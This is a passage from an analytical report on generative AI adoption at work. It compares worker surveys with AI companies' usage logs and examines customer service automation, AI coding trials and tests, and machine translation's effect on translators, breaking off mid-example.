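The 44% is easy to overinterpret. More than half of the workers never use generative AI for their job and count as non-users for every task, so a worker's average is almost bound to be informative about her individual answers. The figure can't show whether the person or the workplace matters more, because the average also reflects her employer's rules, the subscription it pays for and how readily she ticks boxes in a survey. It also can't help forecast use by workers who haven't yet answered, because each worker's average is calculated from the same answers it explains.

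### Does experience spread from one task to the next?

Bick and colleagues propose that learning causes part of the difference between workers. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task if

gain from AI ≥ task barrier + worker barrier + chance factors.

The task barrier covers obstacles that everyone faces, such as confidential data. The worker barrier is personal and falls with experience:

worker barrier = starting barrier − θ × experience,

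where θ measures how much experience helps. Suppose AI would save a clerk 30 minutes a week on reports and 10 on emails, and she won't bother to learn it for less than 20. She starts with reports. If experience lowers her barrier to 5 minutes, she will use AI for emails too, though nothing about emails or the AI has changed.

To test whether experience leads people to use AI for more tasks, Bick and colleagues first compared current users by experience. Those who were already using generative AI six months earlier use it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, with occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks held constant. This is about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that the average worker performs. But early users may be more enthusiastic about AI, and so would use it for more tasks even if they learned nothing from experience.

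The next test uses other people's behaviour to avoid the effect of a worker's own enthusiasm for AI. Suppose two managers both schedule staff. Half of all workers use AI for the first manager's other tasks, and a tenth do for the second's. If the first manager is also more likely to use AI for scheduling, her own enthusiasm is a less likely cause, because the measure of her other tasks leaves out her own answers. Bick and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in a worker's use of AI for her other tasks raises her use for the task in question by 5.4 points, or by 7.0 without controlling for broad occupational groups.

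The two managers may still differ in other ways. One may work in finance and the other in a restaurant, with different computers, employers and data. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation removes most of these differences, but their tasks are so similar that it is hard to estimate the effect of task differences. The estimate drops to 1.3 points, and the uncertainty is so wide that the true effect could be zero or as large as in the main results. Bick and colleagues report this estimate but call it unreliable.

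In their last test, Bick and colleagues find that workers whose tasks make AI use at work more likely also use it more outside work. They estimate that starting to use AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by about 50 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 25 to 75. This is the best evidence that workers themselves carry something over from using AI at work, because an employer's software and permissions matter little at home. But someone who analyses data at work may have more uses for AI at home than someone who stocks shelves, regardless of what she has learned from using it at work.

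Based on the tests, learning probably explains some of the gap between 11% and 44%, though they don't show how much. The tests also suggest that use will deepen as people gain experience, but a newer result from the same survey doesn't fit that well. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts use for work at 40.5% of employed respondents in August 2026, down from the 45% that Bick and colleagues found in May. With about 3,500 workers per wave, random sampling alone would rarely produce a drop this large. A change in who joined the panel could have caused it, and one wave is too little to establish a trend.

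An experiment that trains a randomly chosen group of clerks would show whether they rarely use AI because they lack experience or because of confidential records or a closed booking system. Training should raise their use in the first case, but in the second it will change little until the employer changes the system.

### Work that used to go to a colleague

Bick and colleagues record whether AI helps with a task, but not how much of the task AI does or who did that work before. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers both. In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common O*NET activities for the study. Ipsos recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, which avoids some of the problems of a panel that people join online.

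AI use ranged from 25% of workers who maintain records to 57% of those who design computer systems or software. It was 46% for analysing data and 39% for reading work documents. The design figure is close to the 52% to 60% that Bick and colleagues found for similar activities. The reading figure is well below the 61% they found for reading documents to gather technical information, but theirs is a narrower task that fewer kinds of worker do.

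One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common was analysing data, named by 7.1% of all respondents, followed by reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). Maintaining records has the lowest rate of AI use among the ten activities, but that rate is a share of the people who do the task, while the 5.3% is a share of all respondents. A task that many people do can rank high among all respondents even if few of those who do it use AI.

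Tasks that people already hand to contractors can be separated from the rest of a job, since the contractor works from a written brief and the client judges the result without having watched the work. The third view implies that such tasks should move to AI more easily than those tied into a job. The survey is consistent with this, but Epoch AI didn't ask how often workers gave AI tasks that they had always done themselves, so there is nothing to compare the 20% with.

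AI does most or all of the work for only 10% of people who design systems or software, and for fewer than 7% in each of the other activities. Respondents said the task takes less time in 37% of cases where AI does part of it, and in 53% of cases where AI does most or all of it. About one in six tasks done with AI now takes longer than before. Eloundou and colleagues' scores are based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but workers who get partial help report no time saved in most cases. Some may be using AI to do the task better or more often, which a score based on time can't predict.

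## Why usage logs and surveys disagree, and the case of customer service

Workers can't report AI use that happens without them. If a bank's software sends a customer's question to an AI model and passes back the answer, no employee reports it in a survey, but the AI company has a record of the request. Usage logs should therefore include some AI use that surveys miss. The two sources also disagree about much more than these automated systems, and different companies' logs disagree with each other.

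### How Anthropic counts a task as covered

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines ratings of what AI could do with records of what people do with Claude into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rate it as at least partly feasible for AI (a score of ½ or 1) and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. An occupation's score, called its coverage, is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

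Anthropic has Claude sort conversations into five patterns, listed in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, to tell automation from assistance. Asking Claude to critique a draft or explain something, or working with it to refine an idea, counts as assistance. Giving it a task to finish alone, or with only small corrections from the user, counts as automation. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, about 40% of requests in ordinary Claude accounts and 70% of those sent by other companies' software were automation. The sorting relies on the transcript alone, so a request for a whole letter counts as automation even if the user then rewrites most of it in a word processor.

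Here is an invented customer service job.

| Task | Share of time | Claude use in the logs | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering billing questions | 40% | Automated | 1 | 0.40 |
| Writing up calls | 20% | Assistance | ½ | 0.10 |
| Calming angry callers | 30% | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Unpacking returned goods | 10% | None, and rated infeasible | 0 | 0 |

The job's coverage would still be 0.5 if ten times as many companies automated their billing questions, because that task has already passed the threshold. Coverage therefore measures how much of a job's work appears in the logs in noticeable amounts, not the share of people in the job who use AI.

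Massenkoff and McCrory used data from August and November 2025 and split the counts between tasks with very similar descriptions. They acknowledge making judgment calls at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. Different choices gave almost the same ranking of occupations, which is reassuring about the method. But every variant used the same Claude traffic, so the check can't show whether another company's logs would produce the same ranking.

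### Where use falls and how much work it reaches

In Anthropic's four previous reports on Claude use, 97% of use was on tasks rated feasible in 2023. Tasks that a language model could speed up on its own made up 68% of use, and those that need extra software made up 29%. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models with extra software could speed up roughly half of all tasks, so if people had picked tasks at random, only about half of use would have been on feasible ones. The higher actual share is good evidence for the text view, at least as an account of where people don't use AI.

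Some of the 97% probably comes from how the chats are sorted, though. A chat is text, so a program that matches chats to task descriptions will tend to choose descriptions of written work. If a roofer asks Claude how many tiles to order, the chat will probably go under estimating materials rather than laying roofs. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, by contrast, about a third of the workers who position tools or equipment said they use AI for that task.

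Coverage is much lower than feasibility. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work is rated feasible but coverage is 33%. This is consistent with the 97%, which measures where Claude use falls, while the 33% measures how much of the work it reaches. Coverage is also lower because assistance counts at half weight. If all the use in these occupations were automation, Claude would be reaching tasks that take up 33% of working time, and if all of it were assistance, 66%. The true figure must lie between the two, so the gap between feasibility and coverage is partly a result of giving half weight to the work programmers do alongside Claude.

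Rare tasks and rival products may explain some of the remaining gap, as they do for other zeros in the logs, but some tasks face obstacles unrelated to the model's ability. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they haven't seen Claude doing it. They suggest legal limits, special software and the need for a person to check the work as general reasons for such gaps.

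### Why a chat lands under the wrong task

The logs have a more basic weakness, which Bick and colleagues describe in the same paper as their survey. O*NET's tasks combine an activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation, so matching a chat to the right task requires knowing the user's job, but the company usually knows only what the user typed. If an economics professor asks AI to help analyse data for her research, the O*NET task is "Research topics in area of expertise". A program reading only the chat may well choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which isn't on O*NET's list for economics professors.

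Tasks with general names therefore receive chats from every kind of job. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages, though only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Other workers who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report. Claude's largest category is designing computer systems or applications (16.7%), and for Microsoft's Copilot it is gathering information (23.2%). The ten largest of the 332 activities account for 46% to 61% of use in each company's logs, but 22% in the survey.

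Bick and colleagues compared how AI use is divided among these 332 activities in the survey and in the three sets of logs.

| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

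All six correlations of shares are below 0.4. The rank correlations are considerably higher, especially between companies, because a few very large categories can no longer dominate the result. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the squared disagreement between the survey and each set of logs. The sources agree moderately about which activities attract more AI use, but hardly at all about how much more.

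If the sources disagree mainly because similar activities are easy to confuse, merging those activities should bring the sources closer together. With the 332 activities merged into nine, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises to 0.94, and the survey's correlations with these two rise to 0.58 and 0.56. Copilot's correlations remain low, at 0.20 with the survey and 0.04 with Claude. Copilot must differ for some other reason, perhaps who uses it or what they use it for.

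The survey has its own bias, because it offers each worker only ten activities from her own occupation. A solicitor who has AI edit her letters can't tick editing if her list doesn't include it, so the survey was bound to find little editing. Bick and colleagues accept that chat logs may suit a simpler list of basic activities. When an earlier wave of their survey asked about such activities, writing ranked first, as in OpenAI's data. Their objection is stronger against using logs to rank occupations. If a solicitor's edits count as the work of editors, the logs will overstate AI use among editors and understate it among solicitors.

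In an Anthropic survey of Claude users that began in April 2026 and was linked to their sessions, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for tasks other than management, though managers may simply be more willing to answer surveys. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, directing an organisation's operations is the largest category of AI use, at 4.1%, but its share is 0.2% for Claude and rounds to zero for ChatGPT and Copilot.

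### What a share of chats measures

Even a perfectly sorted log wouldn't give adoption rates. The number of chats about a task is

workers who do the task × share of them who use AI × chats per user.

Suppose that out of 1,000 workers, 500 write routine emails, and 20% of them use AI for it, with one chat each per week. Ten write legal briefs, and 60% of them use AI for it, with five chats each per week. The log would then show 100 chats about emails and 30 about briefs. From the log alone, AI would seem much more popular for emails, although the adoption rate for briefs is three times as high.

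The last factor depends partly on how the company counts. OpenAI counts each message and Anthropic each conversation, while Microsoft can divide one conversation among several activities. Lee and colleagues add that one task may take several sessions, that one session may cover several tasks, and that a record of use doesn't show whether the worker relies on AI.

This matters for *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, which tries to explain Claude use by seven features of tasks. Its researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate O*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on 35 points, five for each feature, and averaged the five ratings to score each feature. They then compared the scores with each task's share of about four million Claude conversations. Claude was used more for tasks that call for new ideas (a rank correlation of 0.173) or involve a lot of information (0.157), and less for tasks that have predictable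 outcomes (−0.135) or that people repeat often (−0.131).

These are the strongest correlations in the study, and the largest accounts for only about 3% of the differences in rank. The study also has no data on how many people do each task. Idea generation may appear in more conversations because more of Claude's users do that kind of work, even if they are no more likely to use AI for it than for other work.

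The ratings are also partly circular. One of the five points under "routine" is "susceptibility to automation", so the model's guess about whether software could take over a task is used to help explain whether people give it to software. This seems unlikely to have inflated the headline result, because routine tasks attracted less use, whereas a correct guess about automation should have linked them with more.

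The analysis also leaves out most tasks. It covers 3,514 of the roughly 18,800 in O*NET, and even the least popular of these has 0.002% of conversations. Tasks that nobody brings to Claude, including most physical work, are missing. The study can therefore compare heavily used tasks with lightly used ones, but it provides little evidence about why people don't use AI for the rest.

The researchers also sorted the tasks into three groups and found the most use per task in "dynamic problem solving". The paper reports that the average task in this group accounts for 3.31% of conversations, compared with 2.45% for procedural and analytical work. These figures can't be right, because there are 2,100 problem-solving tasks, and at 3.31% each they would add up to nearly 7,000%. The averages would fit the rest of the paper if they were a hundred times smaller. A few very popular tasks account for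 most of the difference between the groups, and the top 5% of all tasks account for 59% of the conversations.

All five aspects of social intelligence, such as emotional demands and the need to collaborate, were almost uncorrelated with AI use. The researchers conclude that social skills will remain a human advantage, but if dealing with people kept workers from using AI, the correlations should have been negative. Among the tasks that people bring to Claude, the social ones get about as many chats as the others, as one would expect if relationships limit automation but not assistance.

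### Exposure scores and Claude use

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure measures with Claude use in 586 occupations. The ordinary correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, so no measure explains more than about 13% of the variation in Claude use between occupations. The rank correlations were higher, from 0.49 to 0.64. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the best scores explain about half of the variation between occupations.

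Much of the shortfall comes from a few occupations. Programmers and software developers account for over 13% of all use, and programmers sit more than 11 standard deviations above their predicted level, which no score limited to a normal range could match. Adhikari also uses each occupation's share of conversations without dividing by the number of people who work in it, so a large occupation can look like a heavy user. One of the seven measures is based on real Copilot conversations rather than judgments of what AI can do, yet it had the lowest rank correlation with Claude use (0.49, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4's 2023 ratings), another sign of how much the choice of product matters.

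Adhikari found that office and administrative workers used Claude less than their exposure predicts, with some of the largest shortfalls among payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries. He attributes this to rigid software and compliance rules. Clerical workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues also used AI less than predicted, so the way either source collects its data can't fully explain the pattern.

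*Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026) did correct for the size of occupations, dividing each group's share of British Claude conversations by its share of employment. The rank correlation between this measure and the language version of Felten and colleagues' index was 0.43. With only 15 broad groups, the plausible range runs from −0.08 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with anything from no link to a strong one. Leaving out farming, where a few users can change the figures a lot, raises the correlation to 0.59.

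Computing and mathematical work accounts for 5.5% of British employment but 26.8% of Claude use. Legal work ranks first on Felten's index but only ninth in Claude use according to the paper's text, and eleventh according to its table. Coverdale says one possible reason is that British law firms mostly buy Microsoft Copilot, which Anthropic's data can't record, and that regulators' caution and professional habit may also contribute. The American survey makes the Copilot explanation more likely, since half of the workers who research laws and precedents say they use AI for it. But Britain may differ, and legal research is only one part of a lawyer's work.

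### Seventy per cent and thirty per cent

The gap between usage logs and surveys is widest in customer service. The coverage figures in this table come from Anthropic's list of the most exposed occupations, as The Decoder reproduces it, and the other figures come from Bick and colleagues.

| Occupation | Coverage in Claude's logs | Workers who report using AI | Rate predicted from the broad score |
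|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% | not listed |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% | 56.1% |

The two figures in the second row measure different things, so both can be right. The 70.1% is a weighted share of the job's tasks, and the 30.1% is a share of the people who do the job. Reading both as estimates of how many representatives use AI would be an example of the problem that worries Mousa (2026) in *Nobody knows what 'AI exposure' means*, which is that most people don't know what exposure indices capture.

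Suppose a company has 100 representatives, 30 of whom each ask a chatbot five questions a day. The company also runs an automated system that answers 10,000 enquiries a day. A survey of the staff finds that 30% use AI. The AI company's log for that day contains 10,150 requests, almost 99% of them automated. Adding a second system of the same size would nearly double the number of requests and leave the survey result unchanged.

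If such systems explain the gap, customer service should stand out in the requests software sends rather than in the chats people type, and it does. Massenkoff and McCrory say they increasingly see the occupation's main tasks in the automated requests companies send directly to Anthropic. According to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might*, customer service was still a mainstay of these requests in Anthropic's data from early 2026, especially automated help with payments and billing.

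Adhikari's comparison provides a second test because its data, from March 2025, covered only chats. In those data, office and administrative work, which includes customer service representatives and data entry keyers, falls below its predicted use, as it does in the survey. When Massenkoff and McCrory include automated traffic, both occupations rank in the top three. The two analyses are hard to compare, however, because they use different months and measures. Anthropic could settle the matter by calculating coverage for the same month with and without automated traffic.

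Programmers have high figures in both the logs and the survey, and they also account for a lot of automated use. Data entry keyers reported little AI use in the survey, although their work is text and is easy to check, but in the logs AI does a good deal of this work. Part of the reason is probably that a programmer sets up the automation herself and knows about it, while a keyer usually doesn't set up the system that reads scanned forms and may never see it.

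Logs can also exaggerate AI use in customer service. "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" accounts for at least 7% of Copilot use in the comparison by Bick and colleagues. Some of those users are surely representatives drafting replies. But a program without information about who is typing might also put a customer under that heading when she asks Copilot why her printer won't connect.

### Why so few representatives report using AI

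Hidden systems explain why the logs show more AI in customer service than the survey does. They don't explain why the survey's rate is half of what the exposure score predicts, because the score predicts the representatives' own use. Other clerical jobs have the same shortfall, so obstacles common to these jobs, such as confidential records and fixed procedures, probably explain part of it.

AI can help customer service agents. Economists studied about 5,000 agents at a software company that introduced an AI chat assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, with the least experienced gaining the most while the best gained little. The company chose the tool and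 built it into the agents' software, so they didn't have to work out for themselves how to use a chatbot at work.

An assistant like this could also lower the rate in a survey, because a representative may not think of replies suggested by her usual software as generative AI. The survey can't show how common this unnoticed use is in customer service. Researchers could find out by asking both representatives and their employers whether the software suggests replies.

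The adoption rate in a survey also depends on who remains in the job. Suppose 50 representatives answer chats, 25 of whom use AI, and 50 answer the phone, five of whom use AI. The adoption rate is 30%. The company then hands most chats to an automated system and keeps ten people for the difficult ones, five of whom use AI. Now ten of the 60 remaining representatives use AI, or 17%. AI does much more of the work, but the survey appears to show its use falling.

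Statements from two companies suggest that changes on this scale happen. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents, a figure that depends on how many chats it assumes a person would handle. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

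In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna's use of AI kept growing, so a forecaster who took the new hiring as a retreat from AI would have been wrong about uptake.

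CMSWire reports research by the consultancies Gartner and Forrester suggesting that companies that focus only on cutting staff often rehire for similar work within a few years, because they overestimated what AI could do and underestimated how complicated customers' needs are. This fits the third view's claim that relationships and the rest of the job protect people from replacement. It doesn't support the stronger claim that contact with customers keeps AI out, since much of that contact now involves AI.

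The kind of enquiry seems to matter more than the contact itself. Billing questions arrive as text, the customer's account usually shows the answer, and a large company gets enough of them to spread the cost of setting up a system. The text, checking and cost views therefore all predict that companies will automate these questions early, so customer service alone can't show which view is right. A request for a refund that the rules don't cover is also text, but no record settles it and somebody has to take responsibility for the decision. Forecasters could see whether ease of checking makes a difference within a single job if companies published the share of enquiries that AI closes without a person, separately for billing and for disputes. Surveys of representatives and logs of requests can't supply that figure, because representatives don't see the enquiries that never reach them, and an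 AI company doesn't know whether the customer phoned the next day.

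## Software and translation: wide use with and without an automatic check

People use AI widely for both programming and translation. A programmer can find many mistakes within seconds by running the code, which is why those who think people adopt AI mainly where they can check its work use software as their main example. But someone who orders a translation often can't read the result, so if they were right, people would use AI cautiously for translation.

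### What compilers and tests catch

A compiler is a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it can't check whether the code does what it is meant to do. Programmers therefore also write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

Suppose a programmer asks AI for code that adds a 5% fee to invoices more than 30 days overdue. Her only test checks that a $100 invoice 45 days overdue comes to $105.

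| Mistake in the code | Compiler | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to add the fee to the customer's name | Rejects it, in many languages | Never runs |
| Charges 50% | Accepts it | Fails |
| Charges the fee from day 30 instead of day 31 | Accepts it | Passes |
| Charges customers whose contracts rule out fees | Accepts it | Passes |
| Gives the right answers, but nobody can follow the code | Accepts it | Passes |

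More tests would catch the third and fourth mistakes, but only if she thinks of those cases. No ordinary test would catch the last one, which matters when a colleague has to change the code a year later.

Researchers have measured how much tests miss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system solves a problem if its code change passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests. About one in five AI-written changes that had passed the old tests (2,184 of 11,041) failed the new ones, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). *SWE-ABS* also reports a manual check of 100 of these failures. In 47 the logic was wrong, and in 35 the change fixed the main case but missed unusual ones.

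Tests can also reject good code. For 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required something specific to the project's own solution, and the researchers had to rewrite or remove them. OpenAI describes the same fault in the tests that come with open-source projects. Developers write these tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well can fail.

METR (2026) compared tests with human judgement. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed changes to three of the benchmark's projects without knowing whether a person or AI had written them. According to The Decoder, they reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have refused about half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted for maintainers sometimes refusing human changes that their project had accepted. Still, there were only four reviewers, the problems were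 small (the accepted human solutions changed about 17 lines on average), and in practice a developer can revise a refused change and resubmit it.

So programmers still have a lot to read after the tests pass. Tests do make AI easier to use, because an AI agent can run them itself and correct its code before anyone looks at it. This advantage shrinks if AI also writes the tests, because a model that misinterprets the request can make the same error in both the code and the tests, and the tests will still pass. Developers were keen to hand over tedious work such as writing tests in research by Sergeyuk and colleagues, which *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reviews.

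### How much code AI writes

Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which developers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

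The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. It counts a line that a developer accepted from an autocomplete tool the same as a line from an agent that built a whole feature. AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same job.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, but humans remain involved and the work as a whole has not sped up significantly. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88% counts a developer who typed one correction the same as one who rewrote half the change, so it doesn't measure how much work the humans did. But it does show that even at a leading AI company,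 with compilers and tests available, people use AI mostly for assistance rather than automation.

### Trials with and without AI

Developers may use AI because it saves them time, and several trials have measured whether it does.

The largest evidence comes from experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave some of their developers early access to GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with access completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and so a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers only analysed the data. The number of tasks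 is an imperfect measure of output, since developers can complete more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that developers in these trials also compiled their code 38% more often, while the number of code updates rose by only 14%. They may have accepted suggestions, compiled the code to check it and tried again, which would fit the checking view. But less experienced developers adopted Copilot more readily and gained more from it. Both groups did software work at the same companies with the same compilers, so the difference in uptake probably came from the developers rather than from how easily they could check the results.

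In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still overestimated how much it had helped. Both results can be right, because the company trials counted finished tasks among developers with mixed experience, while METR timed experts on code they knew well.

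In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. The low speed-up figures in the discussion of forecasts for 2027 come from this trial.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 4,867 | 26% more tasks | 6% to 46% more |
| METR, February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
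| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the newer results only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have put some people off. The trial therefore tends to leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most. In a progress report the same month, METR concluded that recent models do speed developers up and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

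Developers' refusals to work without AI are better evidence for forecasting uptake than measurements of how long tasks take with and without it. By late 2025, some developers were turning down paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves because they might have to do it without AI. Months earlier, experts had willingly used AI tools that slowed them down. They could run their code, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Even when developers can check the results, they seem to decide whether AI is worth using mostly by feel.

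In METR's May 2026 survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimate of the change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value. METR suspects this is because they remembered the gap between perceived and actual gains in its earlier trial.

### What else could explain software's lead

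Software has several advantages besides compilers and tests. The most obvious is the amount of code on GitHub that AI companies can train on. This can't explain everything, since people have also published enormous numbers of translated texts, and it may matter less in future. In a talk titled *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind described a dwindling supply of human-written training data and proposed that models learn from their own attempts, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. That method needs an automatic way to score each attempt, so a shortage of published code would make tests more important. Schillings also argued that writing code is now comparatively easy for AI, while designing systems, understanding large codebases and planning remain hard. Tests don't cover those parts of the job well either.

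AI companies have also invested heavily in coding. They employ programmers, sell tools to programmers and can use those tools to build their next products. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, put "real-world coding" ahead of office work and cyber defence. But companies may have chosen coding because they could score it, in which case investment would be one of the ways verifiability raises use, not a rival explanation. A field with easy automatic checks and little attention from AI companies would help separate the effects of verifiability and investment.

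Programmers may also have more freedom than clerks to choose their tools, as Bick and colleagues suggest for other heavy users. The open-source developers in METR's trials had that freedom, but programmers inside large companies have less of it. Google DeepMind let some teams use Anthropic's Claude Code, and TechSpot reports that this caused friction among employees over which tools to standardise on. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, so high use at such a company partly reflects a manager's target. Company policies also reduce use. Sergeyuk and colleagues found that they were among the reasons developers avoid AI, along with distrust and AI's poor grasp of context.

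Light regulation is the last possible explanation for software's lead. In most countries, anyone can write and sell an ordinary program without a licence, whereas a person has to qualify before prescribing a drug. But regulators control software for aircraft and medical devices. If light regulation explains much of the lead, programmers in those industries should use AI much less than programmers who build online shops, even though both can compile and test their code. A survey could test this if it recorded programmers' industries as well as their tasks.

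### Checking a language you can't read

Suppose an exporter needs a Korean version of her pump's manual and doesn't read Korean. She could pay a second translator to check the translation, but that adds to the cost. She could also have a machine translate the Korean back into English, which catches some mistakes but misses others. If the manual tells customers to keep the seal dry and the machine translation into Korean uses the word for the animal, the English will still read "keep the seal dry".

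Someone who reads a machine translation of a foreign text can judge whether it is fluent and plausible, but she can't tell whether the machine dropped a "not". Fluency can make such an error harder to notice, because a clumsy sentence would have warned her.

Machine translation spread despite this, long before its quality was good. Google released Translate as an app in 2010, and Frey lists real-time translation apps and tools built into web browsers among the products now in use. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper that tracked job adverts for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019, still described the accuracy and quality of machine translation as persistently low.

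People accepted machine translation without an automatic check partly because they weren't choosing between a machine and a human translator. A tourist looking at a menu would never have hired a translator, so even a rough translation was an improvement. Users also get indirect evidence of quality, such as when a dish translated as fish turns out to be fish, or a foreign seller sends the right part. Someone who speaks two languages can test the tool on that pair and assume it works about as well for others, though this may be wrong for languages with less published text. These signals are weak compared with a test suite, but they were evidently enough for everyday use.

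### Translators' work and pay

Since his 2013 forecast with Osborne, Frey has studied what happened to translators. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets after the Google Translate app appeared, and found that translator employment fell where more people adopted it. The underlying study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 markets.

Such a comparison could mislead if, for example, areas with shrinking economies also had more people looking for free software. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, using only the differences in app use that come from an outside cause. The results agreed with the comparison. The method works only if the outside cause affects translators through the app alone, which researchers can argue for but can't prove.

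They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in other occupations. This is closer to a measure of uptake than the number of translators is. For example, a sales assistant hired partly because she spoke Spanish may now have a colleague who pastes customers' emails into a translation app. Statistics on translators would miss this change because neither of them is a translator.

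The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes a similar pattern. Growth in the number of interpreters and translators slowed sharply around 2010. Their pay relative to the average peaked at about the same time, then declined. More recently, the number of translators has fallen. The columnist argues that an inferior tool may not replace specialists immediately but often takes some of the new work and lowers what people will pay for the rest. The dates alone don't prove that Google Translate was responsible, because 2010 also came just after a financial crisis. The comparison across local markets is stronger evidence, since the crisis was national.

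Freelance marketplaces show more directly what clients decide to buy, as with the sharp fall in Upwork postings for content writing described earlier. That decline fits the checking view, because a client can judge a product description by reading it, but it can't show whether clients would stop hiring freelancers as quickly for work they can't judge. Translation postings could test this if a marketplace separated translations into the client's own language, whose style the client can judge, from translations out of it, which the client can't judge at all. If checking matters much, clients should have stopped hiring people for the first kind sooner.

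### The cost of an error

Bick and colleagues' survey suggested that workers avoid AI for tasks where a mistake would be serious. Translation offers a way to consider this separately from checking, because the client's ability to check stays the same whether the text is a menu or a contract. What differs is the cost of an error that nobody notices in time. For each way of getting a translation, the expected total is

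price + chance of a serious unnoticed error × cost of that error.

In an invented example, a human translator charges $100 for a short document and makes a serious error 1% of the time. A machine translates it for free but makes a serious error 5% of the time. A translator who only reviews the machine's version charges $50, and 1.5% of the reviewed documents still contain a serious error because fluent mistakes are easy to miss. The table gives the expected totals.

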